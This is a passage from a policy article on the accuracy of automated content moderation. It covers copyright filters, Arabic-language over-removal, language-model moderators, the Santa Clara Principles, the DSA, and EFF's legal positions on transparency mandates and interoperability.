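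Dergacheva and Katzenbach used this method to estimate that up to 2.17% of the videos in the sample had been removed because of copyright. In *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD*, published by Wolters Kluwer, they report that France lost more videos overall than Germany, but copyright accounted for 64% of the German removals and 40% of the French ones. They think the most plausible explanation is that Germany's law took effect nearly four months before France's, which took effect on 24 November 2021.

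The evidence for that is thin. Most of the period they studied came before either law, so the gap could be older than Article 17. Germany's limits on automatic blocking should also have lowered its figure. The method counts a musician who closed her own account as a copyright removal, and nobody checked whether the missing videos were lawful. The two researchers cite earlier estimates ranging from about 1% of a random sample of YouTube videos to 15.5% of a sample of parodies. The parody figure is more worrying for free expression because many parodies are legal, but it too includes removals that may have had other causes.

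The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain removals, among other things, and has created a public database of moderation decisions. YouTube reported more than 946,000 decisions about intellectual property in the 30 days before 27 July 2024, more than any other very large platform. These counts include both correct and mistaken decisions.

### Testing filters on lawful uploads

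After the Directive passed, EFF proposed a more direct measurement. It wanted the Commission to recommend that countries that rely on filters maintain test suites, which are collections of files whose legal status is already known. A regulator would run each filter on infringing copies and on lawful material, including quotations, parodies, public-domain works and works licensed for free sharing. EFF noted that regulators already test cars this way and had to overhaul their diesel tests after manufacturers cheated.

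EFF's hardest test case involves two songs that sample the same recording. One uses the sample to criticise the original artist's views, and the filter should allow it. The other uses it in tribute, which the EU's copyright exceptions may not cover, so the filter should block it. EFF admitted that software is very bad at judging intent but said that no one should approve a filter that fails the test. At the time, this would have effectively banned automatic blocking of samples. A regulator could instead use the tests to find out which kinds of lawful upload a filter wrongly blocks, and forbid automatic blocking only for those. The tests would measure s and f for each kind of material, but not the base rate.

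In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert have since done something similar with music, uploading several thousand private videos to YouTube and comparing Content ID's response with each work's copyright status. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The researchers chose the recordings, so these percentages may not hold for YouTube as a whole, and a flag doesn't necessarily block a video. Still, both percentages are far above anything in the dispute figures. The researchers consider the matching technology advanced. They attribute the wrongful flags to "copyright trolls", who claim works they don't own, and the imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules on who gets access to Content ID. Major labels use the system more effectively than independent ones do, so small musicians can be harmed both by false claims on their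 videos and by undetected copies of their own work.

### Arabic posts and evidence of war crimes

On speech outside copyright, EFF wrote in the second part of its 2026 series that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". The figure comes from internal Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. EFF and Kayyali both date the leak to 2020, but Haugen's disclosures became public in 2021, so 2020 is more likely the year of the document.

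Neither gives a denominator. Read literally, the phrase would mean that Facebook deleted 77% of all peaceful posts in Arabic, which is impossible to believe. It probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts that the software deleted as terrorist content were harmless, which would be a precision of 23%. Without knowing how many posts Facebook's staff checked, or how they picked them, it's hard to say how well the number applies beyond that sample.

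Meta's more recent estimate is lower. When it loosened its moderation rules in January 2025, it put its error rate at 10–20%, a range Kayyali says platforms have often quoted. If this is the share of removals that were mistakes, precision across Meta's services was 80–90%. Meta was then arguing that it removed too much, so it had little reason to understate its errors. Mark Zuckerberg also promised to make the filters "require much higher confidence before taking down content".

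The rate in Arabic can be far worse than the average of 10–20%. EFF's summary of a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, gives one reason for such gaps. Companies hire few annotators who speak Maghrebi Arabic or Kiswahili, so the examples used to train classifiers contain mistakes and inconsistencies. The classifiers will repeat those mistakes, removing acceptable posts and leaving up prohibited ones. Kayyali cites another leaked document, according to which automation took down only 0.2% of hate speech in Afghanistan.

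The loss of war footage is better documented. In August 2017 Google announced that software had found over 75% of the videos removed for violent extremism the previous month before any person flagged them. It did not say how many videos were removed by mistake. Around the same time, human rights groups noticed that recordings of abuses were disappearing from YouTube and other platforms. Syrian Archive, which preserves such recordings, has helped restore more than 650,000 items, Kayyali reports. In April 2019 it found that 13% of the videos it had archived from YouTube were no longer public.

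The 13% may include videos that their owners took down. The restorations are stronger evidence, because the platforms themselves put the material back, but they include only cases that an organised group found and pursued. Someone who filmed an air strike may be dead or in hiding when the software removes the video, and unable to appeal. As EFF recalls, Human Rights Watch warned in 2020 that nobody could know how much potential evidence was being lost. Even a filter with a low error rate could remove the only record of a crime.

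### Language models as moderators

Most of this evidence concerns fingerprinting and older classifiers. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, explains that large language models work differently. When a platform changes its definition of hate speech, people have to relabel the examples a traditional classifier learns from. A language model can instead read the written rule along with the post. The platform could tell it to allow extremist slogans when the speaker condemns them, and could change that instruction the same day.

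Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, has a commercial interest in moderation systems of this kind because he co-founded Zentropi, which develops one. He reports that its model, CoPE, applies written policies as accurately as OpenAI's GPT-4o, takes less than a fifth of a second and runs on a single consumer graphics card. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models now exist. In about an hour, he built a tool that detects requests to undress real people in photographs. It performed well on examples from X, but he hadn't tried it on a second set and expected somewhat worse results there. He concedes that performance across languages is hard to test, and that most public benchmarks are published without the instructions their human raters followed.

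Meta said in January 2025 that it had begun using language models for a second opinion on some posts before acting. The formula shows why that could help. Suppose a second model checks the 9,900 correct flags and 99,900 wrong ones from the first row of the table, keeping 95% of the correct flags and clearing 90% of the wrong ones. About 9,400 correct flags and 10,000 wrong ones remain, so precision rises from 9% to 48%. These rates are invented, and the gain shrinks if both systems make the same mistakes, for instance because they learned from the same poor Arabic data.

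After a year-long study, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law opposed using language models for automatic removal. The study's main author, Marlena Wisniak, told Hendrix (2025), in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, that the models still made too many errors in both directions and looked more promising for explaining decisions to users and helping them appeal. Models have improved considerably since then, so her verdict on accuracy may already be out of date. Her concern that many smaller platforms build on the same few models doesn't depend on that verdict. If one of those models treats pro-Palestinian posts as terrorist content, every platform that uses it without correction will do so too. With separate filters, a post that one site wrongly removes may stay up on another.

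EFF's remaining objection concerns rules that people disagree about. Its 2026 series quotes the legal scholar Rachel Griffin, who wrote that perfectly accurate moderation is "intrinsically impossible". Feerst explains why in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*. People can agree on whether a picture shows a dog or a muffin, so engineers can measure a model's errors and reduce them. But well-meaning civic groups define hate speech differently, and a model that follows one definition perfectly will still be wrong by the others.

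This is a good argument against expecting software to end disputes about moderation, but human moderators face the same disagreement, and they apply the rules less consistently when they are tired or badly trained. The argument also doesn't cover every error. It is often clear from a video whether it quotes a song to criticise it, and a model that can interpret speech could detect many lawful uses that fingerprinting misses.

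## What EFF asks for instead: the Santa Clara Principles and user choice

In May 2018 a small group of academics, lawyers and campaigners, including EFF, set out the Santa Clara Principles, named after the Californian city where they had first met. Under the principles, a platform should publish how many posts it removes and accounts it suspends, tell each affected user which rule the post broke, and offer an appeal to a person who had no part in the original decision. According to the coalition's history of the principles, companies disclosed very little at the time about how they enforced their rules.

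The coalition reopened the text for revision two years later. Few groups had worked on the first version, and allies in the Global South pointed out that companies spent more on explanations and appeals in some countries than in others. Platforms had also begun to demote posts, showing them to fewer people, which the 2018 text didn't cover. Then, during the pandemic, companies sent human moderators home, and some services suspended appeals altogether.

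The consultation on the Santa Clara Principles received nearly thirty detailed submissions from about eighteen countries, according to its report. The Palestinian group 7amleh wanted platforms to reply to users in Arabic when they take down Arabic posts. InternetLab, from Brazil, suggested having human moderators and software review the same sample of posts and publishing how the results differed. Lawyers' Hub, from Kenya, wanted software only to flag posts and people to remove them wherever possible. The coalition adopted the demand about language but didn't go as far as Lawyers' Hub on automation.

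More than a dozen organisations wrote the revised version, which appeared on 8 December 2021, according to New America's *The Santa Clara Principles 2.0* (2021). It has five foundational principles for companies of every size: respect for human rights and due process, understandable rules, knowledge of local languages and cultures, openness about state involvement, and reliable systems that users can understand. The operational principles, which are mainly for the largest or most mature companies, expand the original demands for numbers, notice and appeal.

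Under the revised Santa Clara Principles, companies should use automation to find or remove posts, with or without human review, only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy. The principles set no threshold and don't specify which measure of accuracy to use. As the base-rate formula shows, a filter that passes 99% of lawful uploads can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags.

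Under a separate part of the Santa Clara Principles, governments should let companies publish the removal demands they receive, should report those demands themselves, and should consider how to encourage transparency, "including through regulatory and non-regulatory measures".

### One removal under the Principles

Suppose a classifier removes the journalist's video because of the thirty seconds of recruitment film. Under the 2021 text, the platform must identify the video, name the specific rule it broke and tell her that software detected it. If a police unit flagged the video, the platform must name the unit unless the law forbids this. The notice should be in the language of her post or user interface and explain how to appeal and by when. She should still be able to read it if the platform has suspended her account. Visitors to the video's old address should also find a notice.

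A person or panel not involved in the first decision then hears her appeal. They must know the language and cultural context. She can send them extra information, for instance that she shows the film to criticise it. They must tell her the result and the reasons for it. The company should consider a faster procedure for time-sensitive material, such as political posts during an election.

Her case also goes into a public report, ideally quarterly and in a machine-readable format. The company should publish how many appeals succeeded against removals that began with automated detection, broken down by format and type of violation. It should also explain where it uses automation, the main criteria the software applies, how accurate the software is in different languages, and whether the company takes part in shared hash databases. The accuracy figures matter most, because counts of successful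 appeals leave out everyone who never appealed.

### Who signed and who complied

Twelve companies and services endorsed the 2018 version: Apple, Facebook, GitHub, Google, Instagram, LinkedIn, Medium, Reddit, Snap, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube. Several shared a parent company, so the twelve had nine owners in total. EFF secured the endorsements in 2019 through *Who Has Your Back?*, its project for ranking companies' policies.

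Companies endorsed the principles much more readily than they followed them. By the time of the consultation report, the coalition judged that only Reddit had implemented the 2018 text in full and that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter fell well short. The coalition was applying its own standards, and the short 2018 version required much less than the current one.

The coalition responded with more detailed requests in the Santa Clara Principles' *Toolkit for Social Media Companies*, which asks each company to publish a road map with target dates and the resources assigned to each language and region, report progress twice a year, and name a contact for questions from civil society.

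### What the Digital Services Act adds

Much of what the coalition requested is now EU law under the DSA, which has applied in full since February 2024, though some details differ.

| | Santa Clara Principles (2021) | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation to the user | Rule broken, how the platform found the post, any state involvement | Facts relied on, legal or contractual ground, use of automation, ways to contest |
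| Appeal | A new person who knows the language and context | Qualified staff supervise, and software may not decide alone |
| Reports on automation | Accuracy by language and type of content, ideally every quarter | Accuracy indicators and possible error rate, yearly or, for the largest platforms, every six months |
| Penalty | None | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

Besides the fines, the DSA gives users recourse when a company rejects their appeal. The journalist could take her case to a certified out-of-court body, whose decision wouldn't bind the platform, or she could sue. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their systems pose to free expression and other rights, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

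The Principles are stricter than the DSA on a few points. The DSA doesn't require a different person to hear the appeal. It also requires the platform to tell her who reported the video only where this is strictly necessary, so she might never learn that the complaint came from the police.

### EFF's eight recommendations

In the second part of its July 2026 series, EFF urged companies to commit to the 2021 Principles and added eight recommendations. The first six are for companies and the last two for lawmakers:

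1. Use automation to help human moderators, for example by flagging and prioritising posts, and not to replace them.
2. Be open about when and how automation affects decisions.
3. Audit automated systems regularly for bias, especially in languages with little training data, among marginalised groups and in conflict zones.
4. Let users appeal and explain the context, and have human moderators decide the appeals promptly.
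5. Assess regularly how moderation affects human rights, and publish the results.
6. Audit outside vendors against the same standards.
7. Avoid laws that "effectively or explicitly" require automated moderation.
8. Don't dictate platforms' technical and design choices in order to favour or disfavour particular expression.

The word "effectively" in the seventh recommendation matters because it covers laws like Article 17, which never mention filters. The fourth recommendation is probably the most expensive for companies, but it is far cheaper than having people review every upload. YouTube's uploaders disputed 12.8 million Content ID claims in 2025, and YouTube now leaves most of these disputes to rightsholders. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the work would fill about 1,200 full-time jobs, compared with the 76,000 that EFF once estimated for watching every upload. Ten minutes is a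 guess, and more people would appeal if they expected a fair hearing, but a company of Google's size could afford the reviewers.

### Can appeals fix a system?

Legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks reformers have put too much effort into individual cases. Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that correcting errors one at a time can't govern a system this large and changeable, and that the most important decisions come earlier, when a company designs its rules and tools. If a classifier was trained on poor Arabic data, a successful appeal restores one post, but the classifier keeps removing others like it, and people who don't appeal get no remedy.

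Cory Doctorow, EFF's campaigner against copyright filters, called Douek's critique of the existing approach "blazing" and "lucid" on his blog, Pluralistic (2022).

Kate Klonick, whose research on platforms Douek had criticised, responded in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). She agrees that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little. But she argues that individual decisions are part of any system, and that playing them down could undo protections that campaigners fought hard to win. Douek also proposes annual moderation plans, compliance reports and audits, overseen by a government agency. Klonick doubts that more reports would fix what Douek calls "transparency theater", and thinks it dangerous to let an agency enforce an undefined standard of "quality" over citizens' speech.

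Douek's criticism applies more to the 2018 Principles than to the current ones, under which companies should monitor the quality of their decisions and publish accuracy figures for each language. But the current text only encourages companies to open their systems to outside auditors. In the EU, the DSA requires the largest platforms to undergo audits and carry out risk assessments. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder, 2024) presents the assessments as a way to deal with the harm that moderation does to society as a whole.

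The principles are also harder for small platforms to meet, because translated notices and independent reviewers cost money. The coalition considered stricter duties for companies above a certain size, but it found no satisfactory measure of size, whether users, capitalisation or geographic reach. It instead treated the operational principles as a standard for comparison that some companies will exceed and others can't yet meet. A company that can't comply should say why and estimate when it will. This approach works as long as the standards are voluntary. Nobody seems to know what compliance would cost a small firm, and the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian group, told the coalition that too little data existed.

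Voluntary standards are also weak because they depend on companies choosing to follow them, as the record of the twelve endorsements shows. Cohn described EFF's method to Patel as using "the bully pulpit to yell at them". She added that many people inside the companies want to do the right thing and that the Principles give them an outside reference point. The method has sometimes worked. After a coalition wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in 2018, Facebook extended appeals to most of its rules. But companies can also withdraw what they have granted, as some did during the pandemic, and EFF wrote in 2026 that researchers in the Arabic-speaking world report that ways to get a remedy "have all but collapsed". The DSA is clearly stronger on this point, since a platform that drops its appeals process in Europe risks a fine.

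### Why EFF opposes laws that compel disclosure

Neither EFF nor the coalition behind the Santa Clara Principles wants them written into American law. In the Principles' *A Note to Regulators*, the coalition tells states not to turn the text directly into legal mandates, because costly duties would discourage new companies and could give governments a pretext for restricting speech.

EFF has argued for this view in court. AB 587, a 2022 California law, required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state's attorney general on how they define and moderate hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other contentious categories. Companies that didn't comply faced fines of up to $15,000 a day. X sued, a district judge ruled against the company, and EFF supported X's appeal. In a post about the case, EFF called itself an enthusiastic supporter of transparency but compared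 the law to letting an attorney general listen in on a newspaper's editorial meetings.

The legal dispute was about how strong a justification the state needed for such a law. Courts are fairly lenient when a state makes businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell, but they apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to many other rules that compel speech. EFF's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Plaintiff-Appellant* (2024) argues for strict scrutiny because moderation is a form of editing and involves subjective judgement. It also cites a 1963 case about a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" titles. Unlike California's attorney general, who could seek fines, the commission couldn't punish anyone. A distributor still stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court held that the commission's practice was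 unconstitutional informal censorship.

The brief tries to distinguish AB 587 from the Principles by arguing that the Principles mainly give users information about their own posts, while California wanted to know why companies had left certain posts up. That is a fair distinction, but EFF had already opposed legal requirements that resembled the Principles. The must-carry laws in Texas and Florida also required platforms to notify users of removals and explain them, much as the Principles do. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2023), which five other groups joined, told the Supreme Court that the requirements to explain removals were unconstitutional too.

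EFF also noted that YouTube was already sending notices for about nine million videos a quarter. The Texas law would have added comments, multiplying notices and possible appeals more than a hundredfold. EFF warned that a platform might save money by allowing fewer comments, or by adopting cruder rules that are easier to explain automatically but remove more speech.

Other digital rights advocates disagree. EPIC (2024), a privacy group, supported California and argued that X needed more than hypothetical harm to defeat the law. A New York University law clinic also filed a brief supporting the state on behalf of First Amendment scholars, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *First Amendment and Internet Law Scholars Urge the Ninth Circuit to Protect*.

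The courts have divided as well. According to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, the appeals court in the Florida case upheld most of that state's disclosure rules, and the one in the Texas case upheld the whole Texas law. In July 2024 the Supreme Court treated the moderation of a feed as protected expression but sent both cases back for closer analysis, as Feiner reports in *Supreme Court protects the future of content moderation*. That September the Ninth Circuit sided with X in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), reversing the order that had denied X a preliminary injunction. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the court regarded a company's view of what counts as misinformation, for instance, as "sensitive, constitutionally protected speech". The same month, the technology trade association CCIA was still contesting Texas's rules on notice,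 complaints and appeals in its *Supplemental Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2024).

EFF's case against AB 587 is convincing, because the state chose politically charged topics and gave an elected official the power to punish companies. Its case against mandatory explanations to users is weaker. The brief acknowledges a significant public interest in transparency, but if EFF is right about the Constitution, American users get an explanation only when the company chooses to give one, while in Germany the journalist would have a legal right to one. EFF can consistently hold that the Constitution forbids a law whose results it would like, but it then needs another way to put pressure on companies.

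### Letting users choose their own moderation

Cohn thinks that pressure should come from competition. She told Patel that EFF took up competition because it kept finding problems that seemed impossible to fix without it. For example, EFF can report bad removals directly to YouTube, but she admitted that this "does not scale".

Cohn's main proposal is interoperability, where services from different companies can exchange posts and messages. Someone could then follow friends on Facebook through another organisation's app, with its own ranking and moderation. She imagined a hundred options, including one from "your local Kiwanis club or the hacker space down the road". She particularly wants what EFF calls adversarial interoperability, where a newcomer can connect to a large network without its owner's permission.

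If the journalist posted her video on such a network, one moderation service might hide it because of the extremist footage and another might show it with a warning. She would then lose only some of her viewers to a false positive, instead of all of them. This would help less if most services relied on the same underlying model. Whoever stored the video would still have to obey Article 17 or the Take It Down Act.

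Users' choices of filter can also harm other people. Someone who is being harassed can filter the abuse out of her own feed, but everyone who picks a looser filter will still see it. Cohn accepted that some lightly moderated communities would turn into echo chambers, and said she didn't mind small ones. She expected most people to avoid toxic places, and predicted that Elon Musk, who was then trying to buy Twitter, would discover that he needed moderation. She spoke hopefully of Bluesky, then a Twitter-backed project for an open protocol. It has since become an independent network whose users can subscribe to outside moderation services.

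Cohn didn't think governments had to be involved, but she thought they could help by creating incentives for competition and stopping dominant companies from blocking rivals. In her view, the government "cannot write the rules for content moderation". Her model was the Carterfone decision, in which the US communications regulator made AT&T let customers connect other companies' devices to its telephone network. That later allowed people to plug in modems and get online at home. She supported many of the proposed antitrust reforms and wanted to change laws that protect incumbents, such as the anti-hacking laws Facebook had used against Power Ventures, a small company that let people see all their social media in one place. She also wanted investors to stop avoiding start-ups that might compete with Google or Facebook.

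EFF's court briefs accept that rules promoting competition and interoperability may be constitutional if they don't target editorial decisions. A platform could object that an outside app that reorders its feed interferes with those decisions. The comparison with telephones is also limited, because a modem carried only its owner's data, while an app with access to someone's Facebook account also receives her friends' posts, which they may never have agreed to share with the app's maker. Interoperability would therefore need strong privacy rules, which EFF also supports.
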